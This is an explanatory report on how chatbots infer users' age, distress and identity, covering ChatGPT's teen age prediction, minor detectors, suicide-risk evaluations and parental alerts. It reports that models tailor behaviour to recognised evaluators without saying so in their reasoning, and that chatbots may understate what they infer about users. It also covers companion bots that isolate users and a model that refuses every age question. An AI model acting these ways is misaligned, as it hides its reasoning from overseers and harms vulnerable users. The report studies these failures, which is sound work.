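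*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved, using data donated by 80 regular users. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no request to remember anything. About half contained psychological information, such as that a user "has a fear of failure". ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the entries, and its labels for which ones contained personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

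The researchers judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written. But an accurate note can still lead to repeated wrong guesses about the user. If ChatGPT correctly records that a man designs clothes, every later conversation may begin with the kind of cue that led Gemma to treat a man as a woman. Memory also combines cues from months of conversations, which may make guessing easier than it was for Kimi with one conversation. The probe experiments described above did not test this.

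There is some evidence that stored information about a user's identity affects how models respond in unrelated tasks. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude an e-mail address and a memory file identifying the user. When the user was a well-known AI researcher, Claude became less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, by 1.4 percentage points on average and by more for a few individuals. In a simpler test on 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence when told that the user was one particular Anthropic researcher. Recent GPT and Claude models hardly ever mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, so a developer who looked for tailoring only there would have missed it. The models could recognize these users because they were famous, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how models would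 treat a bereaved stranger.

### Tailoring without a detector

A company can truthfully say that it has no system for detecting vulnerable users and still ship a chatbot that answers them differently. In a possible example of this, Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, given a minimal prompt, asked higher-risk participants fewer follow-up questions. If nobody has decided how the chatbot's behavior should change, it might give gentler advice to a grieving user, but it might also agree with a paranoid one.

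It is uncertain how much of this happens in commercial chatbots. The clearest effects come from small models and from questions of taste, such as films, while salary advice differed only slightly between groups. Outsiders can't train probes on ChatGPT or Claude because the companies don't release the activations, but they can send pairs of conversations that differ only in a cue, as Yan and colleagues did, and compare the answers. A provider could run the same test using a mention of a funeral, a carer or a special school as the cue, and would need to do so even if it had never built a detector.

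## How well can chatbots tell children and teenagers from adults?

ChatGPT has a dedicated system for estimating whether an account belongs to someone under 18, in addition to whatever a language model infers about its users unprompted. OpenAI began rolling it out in January 2026. Since August, it has helped determine who is placed in ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted mode for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter that mode if they state an age in that range or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

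How hard it is for a chatbot to tell minors from adults depends on which ages it has to separate. A five-year-old's spelling is a strong clue that the user is a child, but a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can send the same message about the same exam.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's system uses the user's stated age, the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, their usage patterns over time, and the age of the account. OpenAI doesn't explain how much each signal counts. Each is weak by itself. A father helping with homework asks the same questions about fractions as his daughter would, and heavy use at 1 a.m. could come from a teenager or a nurse on her break. Combining signals should help, since the father and daughter probably use ChatGPT at different hours or differ in what else they ask about. OpenAI also uses the live system to learn which signals improve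 accuracy, so test results may not apply to the version running a month later.

A new age estimate by ChatGPT can move an account into the teen version after months in the adult version, even if its owner gave an adult birth date. The account can move back if a later estimate puts the user at 18 or older. Users moved into the teen version get an email and a prompt to verify their age with Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie or an identity document. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that account's age.

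Repeating the age prediction gives the system more chances to catch a teenager it has missed, but also more chances to wrongly flag an adult as a minor. Suppose it has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a particular adult each month. If the monthly results were independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. In practice, each month's prediction would reuse much of the previous month's data, so the risk would grow more slowly, and it would stop growing once the adult verified their age.

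In its 2025 plan for age prediction, OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It defaults to the under-18 experience when the estimate is uncertain or the account's information is incomplete. How many adults this restricts depends on how confident the system must be before it treats someone as an adult, and OpenAI's descriptions of age prediction don't give that threshold.

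### How often is it wrong?

Those descriptions don't give error rates either. The only public figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which Keegan cites in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The system reportedly classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, a false negative rate that implies a sensitivity of about 88%.

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the 12% miss rate applied "at one point", so it may not describe the current system. It also reports that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week. At that number, a 12% miss rate would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

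It is unclear whether the 12% includes teenagers who give their real age at sign-up, whom ChatGPT puts in the teen version without predicting their age. If it does, the miss rate must be higher than 12% among teenagers who claim to be adults, the group for whom OpenAI needs a prediction.

Nobody seems to have published a rate for the opposite error, adults classified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers have ended up in the teen version, but complaints can't show how often this happens. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment published in October 2026 by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, criticizes OpenAI for not releasing safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check its claims.

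Without the adult error rate, the 12% says little about who is in the teen version. Common Sense Media gives ChatGPT's audience as over a billion people a week. Take a round billion, of whom 100 million are teenagers, and suppose that the system has to find all of them by prediction. With a sensitivity of 88%, it would flag 88 million teenagers. The rest depends on an unknown number, for which the first column tries three values:

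| Share of adults wrongly flagged | Adults flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 12% | 108 million | 45% |

Nearly everyone in the teen version is a teenager in the first row, but most are adults in the last row. All three rows are consistent with the reported 12% miss rate for minors.

### A week of posing as a 13-year-old

Common Sense Media tested the predictor by opening several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and writing as young adolescents for seven days. Its testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, both during and after school hours. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework, summer camp, and needing a parent's permission or a ride. They also told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into the teen version, added visible safeguards,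 or asked for proof of age.

Yet the chatbot's replies took the stated age into account. Fowler (2026), a member of the testing organization, quotes one in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The language model had evidently used the stated age, but whatever sets the account's age category had not acted on it. Common Sense Media warns that a parent who saw such a reply might assume the teen protections were on.

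The testers' sample was small despite the thousand prompts, because the system classifies accounts and they had only several. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a 12% miss rate. If each account had an independent 12% chance of being missed, the system would miss all of three accounts less than 0.2% of the time (0.12³). But the accounts were far from independent. They were all new, had the same false age, and belonged to one team of testers, so whatever made the system miss one probably made it miss the others.

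The testers' accounts may have gone undetected partly because of how they were used. Adults posing as teenagers can write like them but may not reproduce their usage patterns. A week-old account can't show months of activity that rises in the school holidays, and messages sent during school hours may even suggest an adult. A real 13-year-old with a long history might therefore be easier to detect. The test is good evidence that a new account with a false adult age can stay in the adult version for a week, but much weaker evidence about how many teenagers the system misses overall.

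Unfamiliar usage patterns don't fully excuse the system. A new account with hardly any history seems to meet OpenAI's condition of incomplete information, for which it promises the under-18 experience. Perhaps OpenAI treats a stated adult age as enough information, but then the default would do little for teenagers who lie about their age. The system also doesn't need a usage pattern to act on "I'm 13". That statement could be a joke or a line from a story, so moving the account to the under-18 experience at once might be a mistake, but the statement would at least justify asking for verification.

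In a statement published in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI rejected the whole assessment. It said the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work, because most of it may have taken place before parental controls had finished activating. That objection concerns the alerts ChatGPT sends to parents, which Common Sense Media tested separately. The statement doesn't mention age prediction. Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it evaluates.

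### Recognizing a child and carrying on

Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine found a similar gap between recognizing a child and acting on it. For *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, they ran 1,050 scripted conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. Most of the scripts imitated children aged 5, 7, 9 or 11, including their spelling, and the rest imitated teenagers and adults for comparison.

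Some of the children's messages disclosed an age, birthday or school grade, while others only hinted at age by mentioning schoolwork, television shows or video games. After each message, the script prompted the chatbot to estimate the user's age. Every conversation ended with a request for a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot would still respond.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell in the right age group, so for a child any age under 13 would do. These are the combined results for the five chatbots:

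| Child's age | After one explicit statement | After one hint | After six hints in one chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |
| All | 93% | 19% | 42% |

When explicit statements followed the hints in a longer chat, accuracy rose to 99%. A form asking for the user's age would do about as well with honest children. Accuracy from hints alone is a better test of inference, and it fell steeply with age, which the averages don't show. Six hints were enough to identify two-thirds of the five-year-olds but worked in only one of fifteen attempts with an 11-year-old, whose correctly spelled question about single-celled organisms could have come from almost anyone.

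The chatbots did much better with older users, even though those scripts contained only hints. After a single hint, they correctly identified 78% of teenagers and 79% of adults. Teenage and adult topics may reveal age more clearly, or the chatbots could simply tend to overestimate age, which would make them more accurate with adults than with children.

Figueira and colleagues suspect that the chatbots can tell when they are talking to a child but don't admit it, which they call "willful ignorance." In one conversation, ChatGPT correctly told a user born in July 2020 that they were 5, then said it was joking and that they were 16. This is weak evidence because ChatGPT justified the second answer by subtracting 2020 from 2026 and getting 16, which looks more like bad arithmetic than reluctance. But the general suspicion is reasonable. The study counted a refusal to guess as a wrong answer,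 and in the miso soup experiments, models asked directly about a user almost never named the group that their other answers pointed to. A chatbot's stated guess may therefore understate what it has inferred about the user.

None of the five chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child, although the privacy policies of all five companies bar children under 13. (Google makes an exception for children whose parents have set up a supervised account.) The chatbots wrote the poem even for a child who said "i am 9 years old", which is the easiest case to recognize. The researchers ran every conversation without logging in, so ChatGPT had no account history to analyze, and the study doesn't test ChatGPT's age-prediction system.

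### What other companies do

Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, has also announced that it estimates ages internally to find users under 18. Figueira and colleagues note that neither Character.AI nor OpenAI disclosed further details or said whether the estimates apply to children under 13. With Google's supervised accounts, a parent identifies the user as a child, so Gemini doesn't need to estimate the child's age as long as the child uses that account. Supervised accounts don't help if a child opens Gemini without logging in, as the Irvine scripts did.

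Anthropic admits only adults to Claude.ai and has no teen version, so a user found to be a minor loses the account. That makes it reasonable for the company to confirm that a user is a minor before acting. OpenAI can act on a weaker guess, because an adult it mistakes for a teenager keeps the account and loses only some features. Anthropic's classifier for stated ages can't catch a teenager who never mentions their age, which is presumably why the company has also worked on detecting subtler signs.

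### Guessing from the text alone

A service that embeds a chatbot in its own app may have no account history to draw on, only the conversation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a detector for this situation. It is a set of instructions and checks around a small Gemini model, and it works in stages:

1. It decides whether the situation calls for an age estimate at all. A mention of school isn't enough.
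2. It works out whom each clue describes, so that a mother's remark about her son's exams doesn't make her a teenager.
3. It compares the conversation with up to three similar ones from a library, as a check on consistency.
4. It gives a verdict, backed by quotations from the conversation.

The team tested the detector on 1,665 Chinese dialogues, half of them with minors, in which nobody stated an age or a stage of life. Many of the adults were university students or people preparing for professional exams, whose conversations resemble those of schoolchildren. The detector found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the people it flagged were minors. The same Gemini model with an ordinary prompt found 88% of the minors, but only 83% of the people it flagged were minors. The detector's main advantage was therefore that it mistook fewer adults for minors.

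The 94% is a positive predictive value, and it depends on half the speakers being minors. The published figures imply a specificity of about 94% too. On a service where one user in ten is a minor, the value would be

(0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.90) ≈ 0.62

so nearly four in ten flagged users would be adults. For the model with the ordinary prompt, about two in three would be.

When the detector finds too little evidence, it treats the speaker as an adult, which is the opposite of OpenAI's approach. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real service could instead ask the user or choose a more cautious rule. A system's reported accuracy therefore depends partly on how it handles uncertain cases, as well as on the model's ability to judge age.

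Real conversations would probably be harder to classify. Language models wrote the test dialogues from anonymized requests for help and from the topics of textbooks and exams, so the detector had to recognize teenagers as a language model portrays them. In a separate test, the first stage started an age check in only 86% of the cases that called for one. Explicit clues can also make a classifier seem more accurate than it is. After the team trained an existing safety model on dialogues that stated the speaker's stage of life, it missed 47% of the minors in the test dialogues, which didn't state it.

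People find the task difficult too. Fifty adults in their twenties read 40 of the dialogues, most of them chosen to be hard, and were right 73% of the time. On the five borderline dialogues they were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Some conversations may not contain enough information to tell, in which case a better model wouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the detector's output alone to trigger serious automatic action, and want human review and appeal to be available in uncertain cases.

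### Guessing from a voice

Young children often talk to chatbots instead of typing, and a voice carries clues about age that text lacks. In a November study, *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of American children aged 5 to 11 to models that process sound directly. They asked the models whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

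Depending on the model and the recording, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers placed a child over 13. Both extremes came from OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview, tested on the same group of 8- to 11-year-olds. It made the fewest of these errors with 30-second clips and the most when the researchers cut the clips to six seconds. A system that estimates a child's age from a short first question could be far less accurate in use than in its developer's tests on longer recordings.

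Sound helped the models recognize children. From transcripts of the 30-second clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each judged more than half of the children to be over 13, compared with 11.6% and 2.5% from the recordings. Many voice products still convert speech to text before passing it to the language model, so the model can't use the sound of the voice.

The error rate for one answer also understates the risk if a child can try again. With background noise added, Gemini wrongly answered "over 13" only 6.1% of the time, but when asked 27 times about each of 28 children, it gave the wrong answer at least once for 68% of them. Requiring a model to judge a speaker old enough on both the over-13 question and the age estimate brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recording type, though a persistent child could still get through.

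All of these figures measure failures to recognize children. The study included no adult speakers, so a model that called everyone a child would have scored perfectly. It therefore didn't measure how often adults with high voices would be put in a restricted mode. It also included no teenagers, whose voices are presumably harder to classify as under or over 18.

Some of the worst errors came from a software fault rather than from the models' ability to judge a voice. The software that sent recordings to Gemini at first garbled the audio. Gemini still returned confident age estimates, averaging 37 for children whose average age was 7, and described their voices as mature and adult. There was no error message, and the researchers spent months looking for the cause in the recordings.

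In May 2026, partway through the study, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview. When the researchers tested its replacement, it refused every question about whether a speaker was over 13 or over 18. Whether a child then gets the adult version depends on how the developer treats a refusal. The replacement's error rate is 0% if refusals count as "child" and 100% if they count as "adult". The older model's 42.5% error rate on six-second clips becomes 14.7% under the first rule and 80.1% under the second. A company that reports a single accuracy figure for its age check can choose among such widely different numbers unless it also states how it counted refusals.

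## How reliably can distress, grief, isolation or neurodivergence be read from a conversation?

A birth certificate can show whether ChatGPT was right to treat a user as 17, but there is no comparable record of whether that user was in distress on a given night. To measure how often a chatbot misreads distress, grief, loneliness or autism, researchers first have to choose something to compare its conclusions with, and different choices can lead to different answers about the same person.

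### What would a detector be scored against?

Researchers can compare a detector's output with a diagnosis, people's reports about themselves, or labels from annotators who have read the conversation. A diagnosis draws on much more than a chat, including an interview and a medical history. But some people with depression have never seen a doctor about it, and a diagnosis made years ago doesn't show how someone feels during the conversation.

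Self-reports are more current, but people can hide things or take back what they said. In one of Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, a tester described three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote that it had all been a joke. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. If the retraction is taken as true, any earlier warning was a false positive, but a psychiatrist might find the retraction itself worrying.

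Annotators' labels are easier to collect, but annotators work from the same text as the detector. If a suicidal man's messages give no hint of his plans, both will label him as not at risk, and the detector will be scored as correct. A high score against annotators therefore shows that the detector usually agrees with them, but not how many at-risk people both missed.

Mild cases are the hardest to label. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, an October 2026 evaluation led by researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, sorts users' messages into five levels: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning and action. Of the six experts who reviewed the definitions, only four accepted the one for "early signs", the level a detector would need to recognize to catch people early. At least five accepted each of the others. The experts reviewed only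 the definitions, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then applied to the conversations.

OpenAI reports that clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies to people in serious mental health situations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They did not judge whether the user was really in distress, so the figure does not measure how reliably distress can be detected.

### Three widows, one sentence

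Suppose the widow from the 3 a.m. conversation writes, "I just want to be with him again." Many people in ordinary mourning say something like this. It could also come from a woman with depression who has stopped eating properly and no longer enjoys seeing her grandchildren, or from one who has chosen a date to kill herself.

She has told the chatbot that she is bereaved, but it has to infer what her grief means for her safety. Her message doesn't include the evidence for that, such as how long she has felt this way, whether she can still get through the day, and whether she has a plan to harm herself. An annotator who sees only her message also has to guess, so a detector trained on such labels would learn to reproduce the annotators' guesses.

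A clinician who can't tell whether someone is mourning or in danger would ask, and a chatbot can too. But Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT had largely stopped asking teenagers such questions. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, nearly every reply to a prompt that called for crisis help included at least one question, usually a safety check such as whether the user felt faint right now. After the launch, 13% of replies to the same prompts did. The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model may be responsible rather than the teen mode.

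The Singapore evaluation includes an elderly widow who is suicidal in both versions of her story. It has no widow who is grieving but not suicidal, so even a high detection rate for suicidal users wouldn't show how often a chatbot mistakes ordinary mourning for a crisis. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health emergency also have no separate category for grief. A useful test would need bereaved people who use similar words but differ in depression and suicide risk, as assessed by clinical interview.

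### Loneliness, autism, ADHD and disability

Loneliness is a feeling, so a questionnaire measures it more accurately than an outsider's label. Someone who writes "I haven't spoken to anyone today" may be content, and a very lonely person may use ChatGPT only for spreadsheets. Chu and colleagues had loneliness questionnaire scores but didn't use them to test whether GPT-4.1 could identify who was lonely.

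OpenAI measures emotional reliance rather than isolation. It looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The number of emotionally reliant users doesn't show how many are isolated, because someone with a large family can become attached in this way and someone who lives alone may not. A housebound woman whose friends are all online, for example, might talk to a chatbot for hours without neglecting any of them.

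For autism and ADHD, the usual standard is a diagnosis, which depends partly on what the person was like as a child. A conversation might contain blunt phrasing, an intense interest in railway timetables or a complaint about missed deadlines, but plenty of people without either condition write the same things. If diagnoses are used to score a detector, correctly identifying an undiagnosed autistic adult counts as an error. Access to diagnosis may also differ between groups.

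Common Sense Media included ADHD in its prompts, but the testers scored ChatGPT's responses rather than whether it recognized the condition. Psychiatrists had decided that none of the 30 ADHD prompts warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT supplied one for 27. The assessment's broadest definition of a resource includes general medical ones, so some of these may have been sensible suggestions to see a doctor. But if most were helplines, a teenager asking about losing homework would keep getting advice meant for emergencies. Common Sense Media doesn't treat an unneeded referral as a failure in itself, but warns that teenagers may stop reading referrals by the time one matters.

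Disability can also be hard to infer, since a question about wheelchair ramps may come from a wheelchair user, her brother or an architect. OpenAI's estimates, Common Sense Media's assessment and the Singapore evaluation don't report how often a chatbot correctly recognizes autism, ADHD or a physical disability. We can't estimate this from their results on suicide, because a person in crisis may say so outright, while a disabled person asking for a recipe has no reason to mention a disability.

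### How many users show signs of a crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show possible signs of three problems in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the shares into numbers of people, at roughly 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
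| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show signs of more than one problem, so the rows overlap and shouldn't be added together. The two suicide figures are also defined differently. The share of users covers explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

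OpenAI called these estimates initial and warned that they might change significantly as its methods and users changed. They are based on what people wrote, not on clinical examinations, so the 0.15% leaves out users who hide a suicide plan and may include a novelist who writes a convincing farewell letter.

Such small shares make detection difficult. Take 1,000,000 users and a base rate of 0.15%, so that 1,500 of them are at risk. A classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 1,350 and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The positive predictive value is

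1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

so about seven in eight flags are wrong. With the same sensitivity, the result depends almost entirely on how rarely the classifier flags people who are not at risk:

| Specificity | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 93% |

For psychosis and mania, which have a base rate of 0.07%, only about 6% of the first-row classifier's flags would be correct.

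OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its estimates, where it compares the task to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the conversations it is looking for. It doesn't give its own system's sensitivity or specificity there. The classifier in the example would flag 1.1% of all users, more than seven times the 0.15% that OpenAI reports. If OpenAI simply counted the users its system flagged, the system must wrongly flag fewer than 0.15% of users who aren't at risk, which puts its specificity above 99.85%. If the company corrected its count, perhaps by having people check a sample, the specificity could be much lower.

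A second check can remove many of the false positives. If human reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags in the example and reject 95% of the wrong ones, 1,215 correct flags and 499 wrong ones remain, and the positive predictive value rises from 12% to 71%. However, the system then misses 285 people at risk instead of 150. Real reviewers might do worse, since they read the same ambiguous sentences that the classifier got wrong.

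Review also takes staff, since across a billion weekly users the classifier would send more than 11 million accounts to reviewers every week. A company can reduce the load by raising the threshold, which would miss more people, or by reserving human review for a few serious actions. OpenAI also uses automatic responses. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models.

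### Recognizing explicit danger

The Singapore evaluation tested a much easier problem than reading a widow's ambiguous sentence, because its simulated users eventually spoke about suicide openly. It used six simulated users, including teenagers, a middle-aged man and the elderly widow, each in two versions, one thinking about suicide and the other planning it.

A language model played every version in ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbot configurations, for a total of 960 conversations. Three of the configurations were Character.AI characters: a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply matched the seriousness of what the user had disclosed. A conversation normally counted as fully recognized if at least 60% of the replies to risky messages matched. GPT-5.4 also counted harmful behaviors, such as validating a harmful belief or drawing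 the user away from other people.

| Chatbot | Fully recognized: suicidal thoughts | Fully recognized: planning | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% | 83% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 62–88% | 17–28% | 85–93% |

Replika, the other companion app in the evaluation, reached the harm threshold in 77% of its conversations.

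Recognition fell when users moved from thoughts to plans, although plans should be easier to notice. The scoring may explain part of the drop. A conversation could count as only partially recognized if the chatbot missed even one message about planning or action. Conversations about planning presumably contained more of these messages, so there were more chances to miss one. Claude's drop from 100% to 77% is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes plans less well than thoughts.

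Chatbots that recognized risk more often were not always safer. Grok recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations overall and still behaved harmfully at least five times in most of them. Claude recognized planning less often than GPT-5.5 but produced the fewest harmful replies of any system. Among the general-purpose chatbots, better recognition was only weakly correlated with fewer harmful replies (−0.165). A developer who improved detection without changing the replies might protect few people.

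The companion apps did worst on bereavement. When the widow was planning her own death, they averaged 29.2 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 7.7 for the general-purpose chatbots. The bully character had the highest average, 33.4.

All of these figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgment, and the researchers warn that a single judge may be biased towards particular companies' models. The simulated users also wrote partly in Singaporean English, which chatbots trained mainly on American and European text may read differently. Because every simulated user was suicidal, the recognition rates resemble sensitivities, but there is no measure of specificity, so GPT-5.5's 100% can't be converted into a positive predictive value.

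Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT referred teenagers to help. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. ChatGPT for Teens gave a helpline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource for 74% of those prompts, down from 77% before the launch. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the figure was 88% in both rounds, below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires for the most severe harms. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that the three categories that fell short were suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and impaired reality, which covers psychosis and mania.

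A reply that names no helpline doesn't prove that ChatGPT missed the danger. In one conversation about purging, it correctly identified near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as signs of physical danger and told the teenager to see a pediatrician. Yet no eating-disorder reply in either round named a helpline. For depression, the share of replies naming one fell from 63% to 3%. Such a steep fall looks more like a change in how ChatGPT responds to depression than a sudden inability to recognize it. Over the same period, the share of replies that suggested telling a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94% across all 201 prompts.

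OpenAI disputes the decline in helpline referrals. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* reports that, according to the company's own aggregated data, users under 18 saw more helpline resources during the period. Both claims could be true, because Common Sense Media sent the same prompts in both rounds, while the number of helplines that real teenagers see also depends on how many of them use ChatGPT and what they talk about.

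### When does a parent get an alert?

ChatGPT can alert a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's if a conversation suggests suicide, self-harm, violence or, since August 2026, an eating disorder. OpenAI employees review flagged content before anyone contacts the parent, and they aim to do so within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. This kind of second check increases the share of alerts that are correct, but it can miss people.

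Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent account, and divided them among four fictional teenagers. One was suicidal, one self-harmed, one was restricting her food after earlier treatment for an eating disorder, and one was purging. The testers' conversations with ChatGPT lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained an explicit disclosure, and some of the teenagers asked directly for help with harming themselves, but the parent accounts received no alerts.

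Longer testing produced four alerts. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 prompts from a 13-year-old's account over several weeks, and psychiatrists judged that 541 warranted a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a separate account, of which 251 warranted a crisis resource. This triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the dangerous conversations continued.

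Common Sense Media concluded that whether ChatGPT alerts parents seems to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. If that is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year could disclose a suicide plan for the first time without her parents being alerted.

OpenAI gave Common Sense Media another explanation for the lack of alerts, saying that parents can't receive them until accounts have been linked for about three hours. It later added this requirement to its help pages. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and it stood by its interpretation. But it doesn't say how many were in each group, or whether the longer-linked accounts had passed three hours before the dangerous conversations began. According to Engadget, OpenAI also said a technical problem may have delayed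 the messages.

The published results don't show which explanation is right, because the accounts that produced alerts had both long histories and long-standing links. A better test would be to link a new account, wait a day, and then hold a single explicit conversation. If an alert arrived, the three-hour delay would be the more likely reason for the earlier lack of alerts. If repeated tests produced no alert, that would support Common Sense Media's explanation. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts because a child seems to be in trouble that evening may get no warning about what the child writes in the next three hours.

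In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group that many news reports call the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published a smaller test. The group registered four accounts to 13-year-olds, one each in Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, and linked each to a parent account in the same country. Its researchers asked about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none.

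All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT sent none about eating disorders, which looks like a failure because OpenAI had said that alerts would cover them. It also sent none about drugs, but drug use isn't among the topics OpenAI lists. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the group's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents almost every time a child seemed to be in crisis, but that rate depends on which conversations should have triggered an alert. With one account per country, the difference between Ireland and the United States could easily be due to chance.

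OpenAI told Independent en Español, in *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*, that it was hard to draw general conclusions from the method, which it said did not reflect normal use. That is a fair objection to treating the results as a failure rate for real families, but it is less persuasive about the individual misses, because a real teenager can send the same messages. Both groups were looking for alerts that failed to arrive, so their results don't show how many parents would get a false alert because, for example, their daughter was writing an essay about Ophelia's death. With a base rate this low, OpenAI could not raise the number of correct alerts very far without also sending false ones.

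## Which users are misread most often?

An average error rate can hide a group that a system misreads far more often than others. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence by group. The researchers tested how well a language model could guess people's age, gender and country from their real ChatGPT histories. The study doesn't cover distress or disability, but its participants could state their age and country, which gave the researchers a more reliable standard for scoring guesses than exists for grief.

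### Guessing who wrote the messages

In February 2026, ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete chat histories through a crowdworking site and answered a survey about themselves. The histories contained 1.24 million user messages. About a third of these revealed something personal, most often about work, study, habits or mood, and the median user first did so within the first 14% of their history. Less than 2% of the revealing messages stated the user's age or gender.

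The researchers then used Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, to find messages in which users identified themselves, such as "I am a single mom of two", and removed them. They also dropped people with ten or fewer messages, which left 1,057 users. Llama then read the rest of each history, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and made its guess. ChatGPT may have inferred something different about the same people.

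Llama guessed the country correctly for 81% of users, the gender for 76% and the age bracket for 52%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been correct for 43%, 66% and 40%. The country result is the least surprising, since anyone writing in Portuguese was probably Brazilian. Place names may have helped too. The researchers write in the introduction that they removed place names, but in the methods section they describe using them only to study what people disclosed.

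The averages conceal large differences:

| Attribute | Group | Users | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men | 697 | 89% |
| | Women | 360 | 50% |
| Country | India | 456 | 95% |
| | Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| | Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| | Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Age | 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| | 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| | 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
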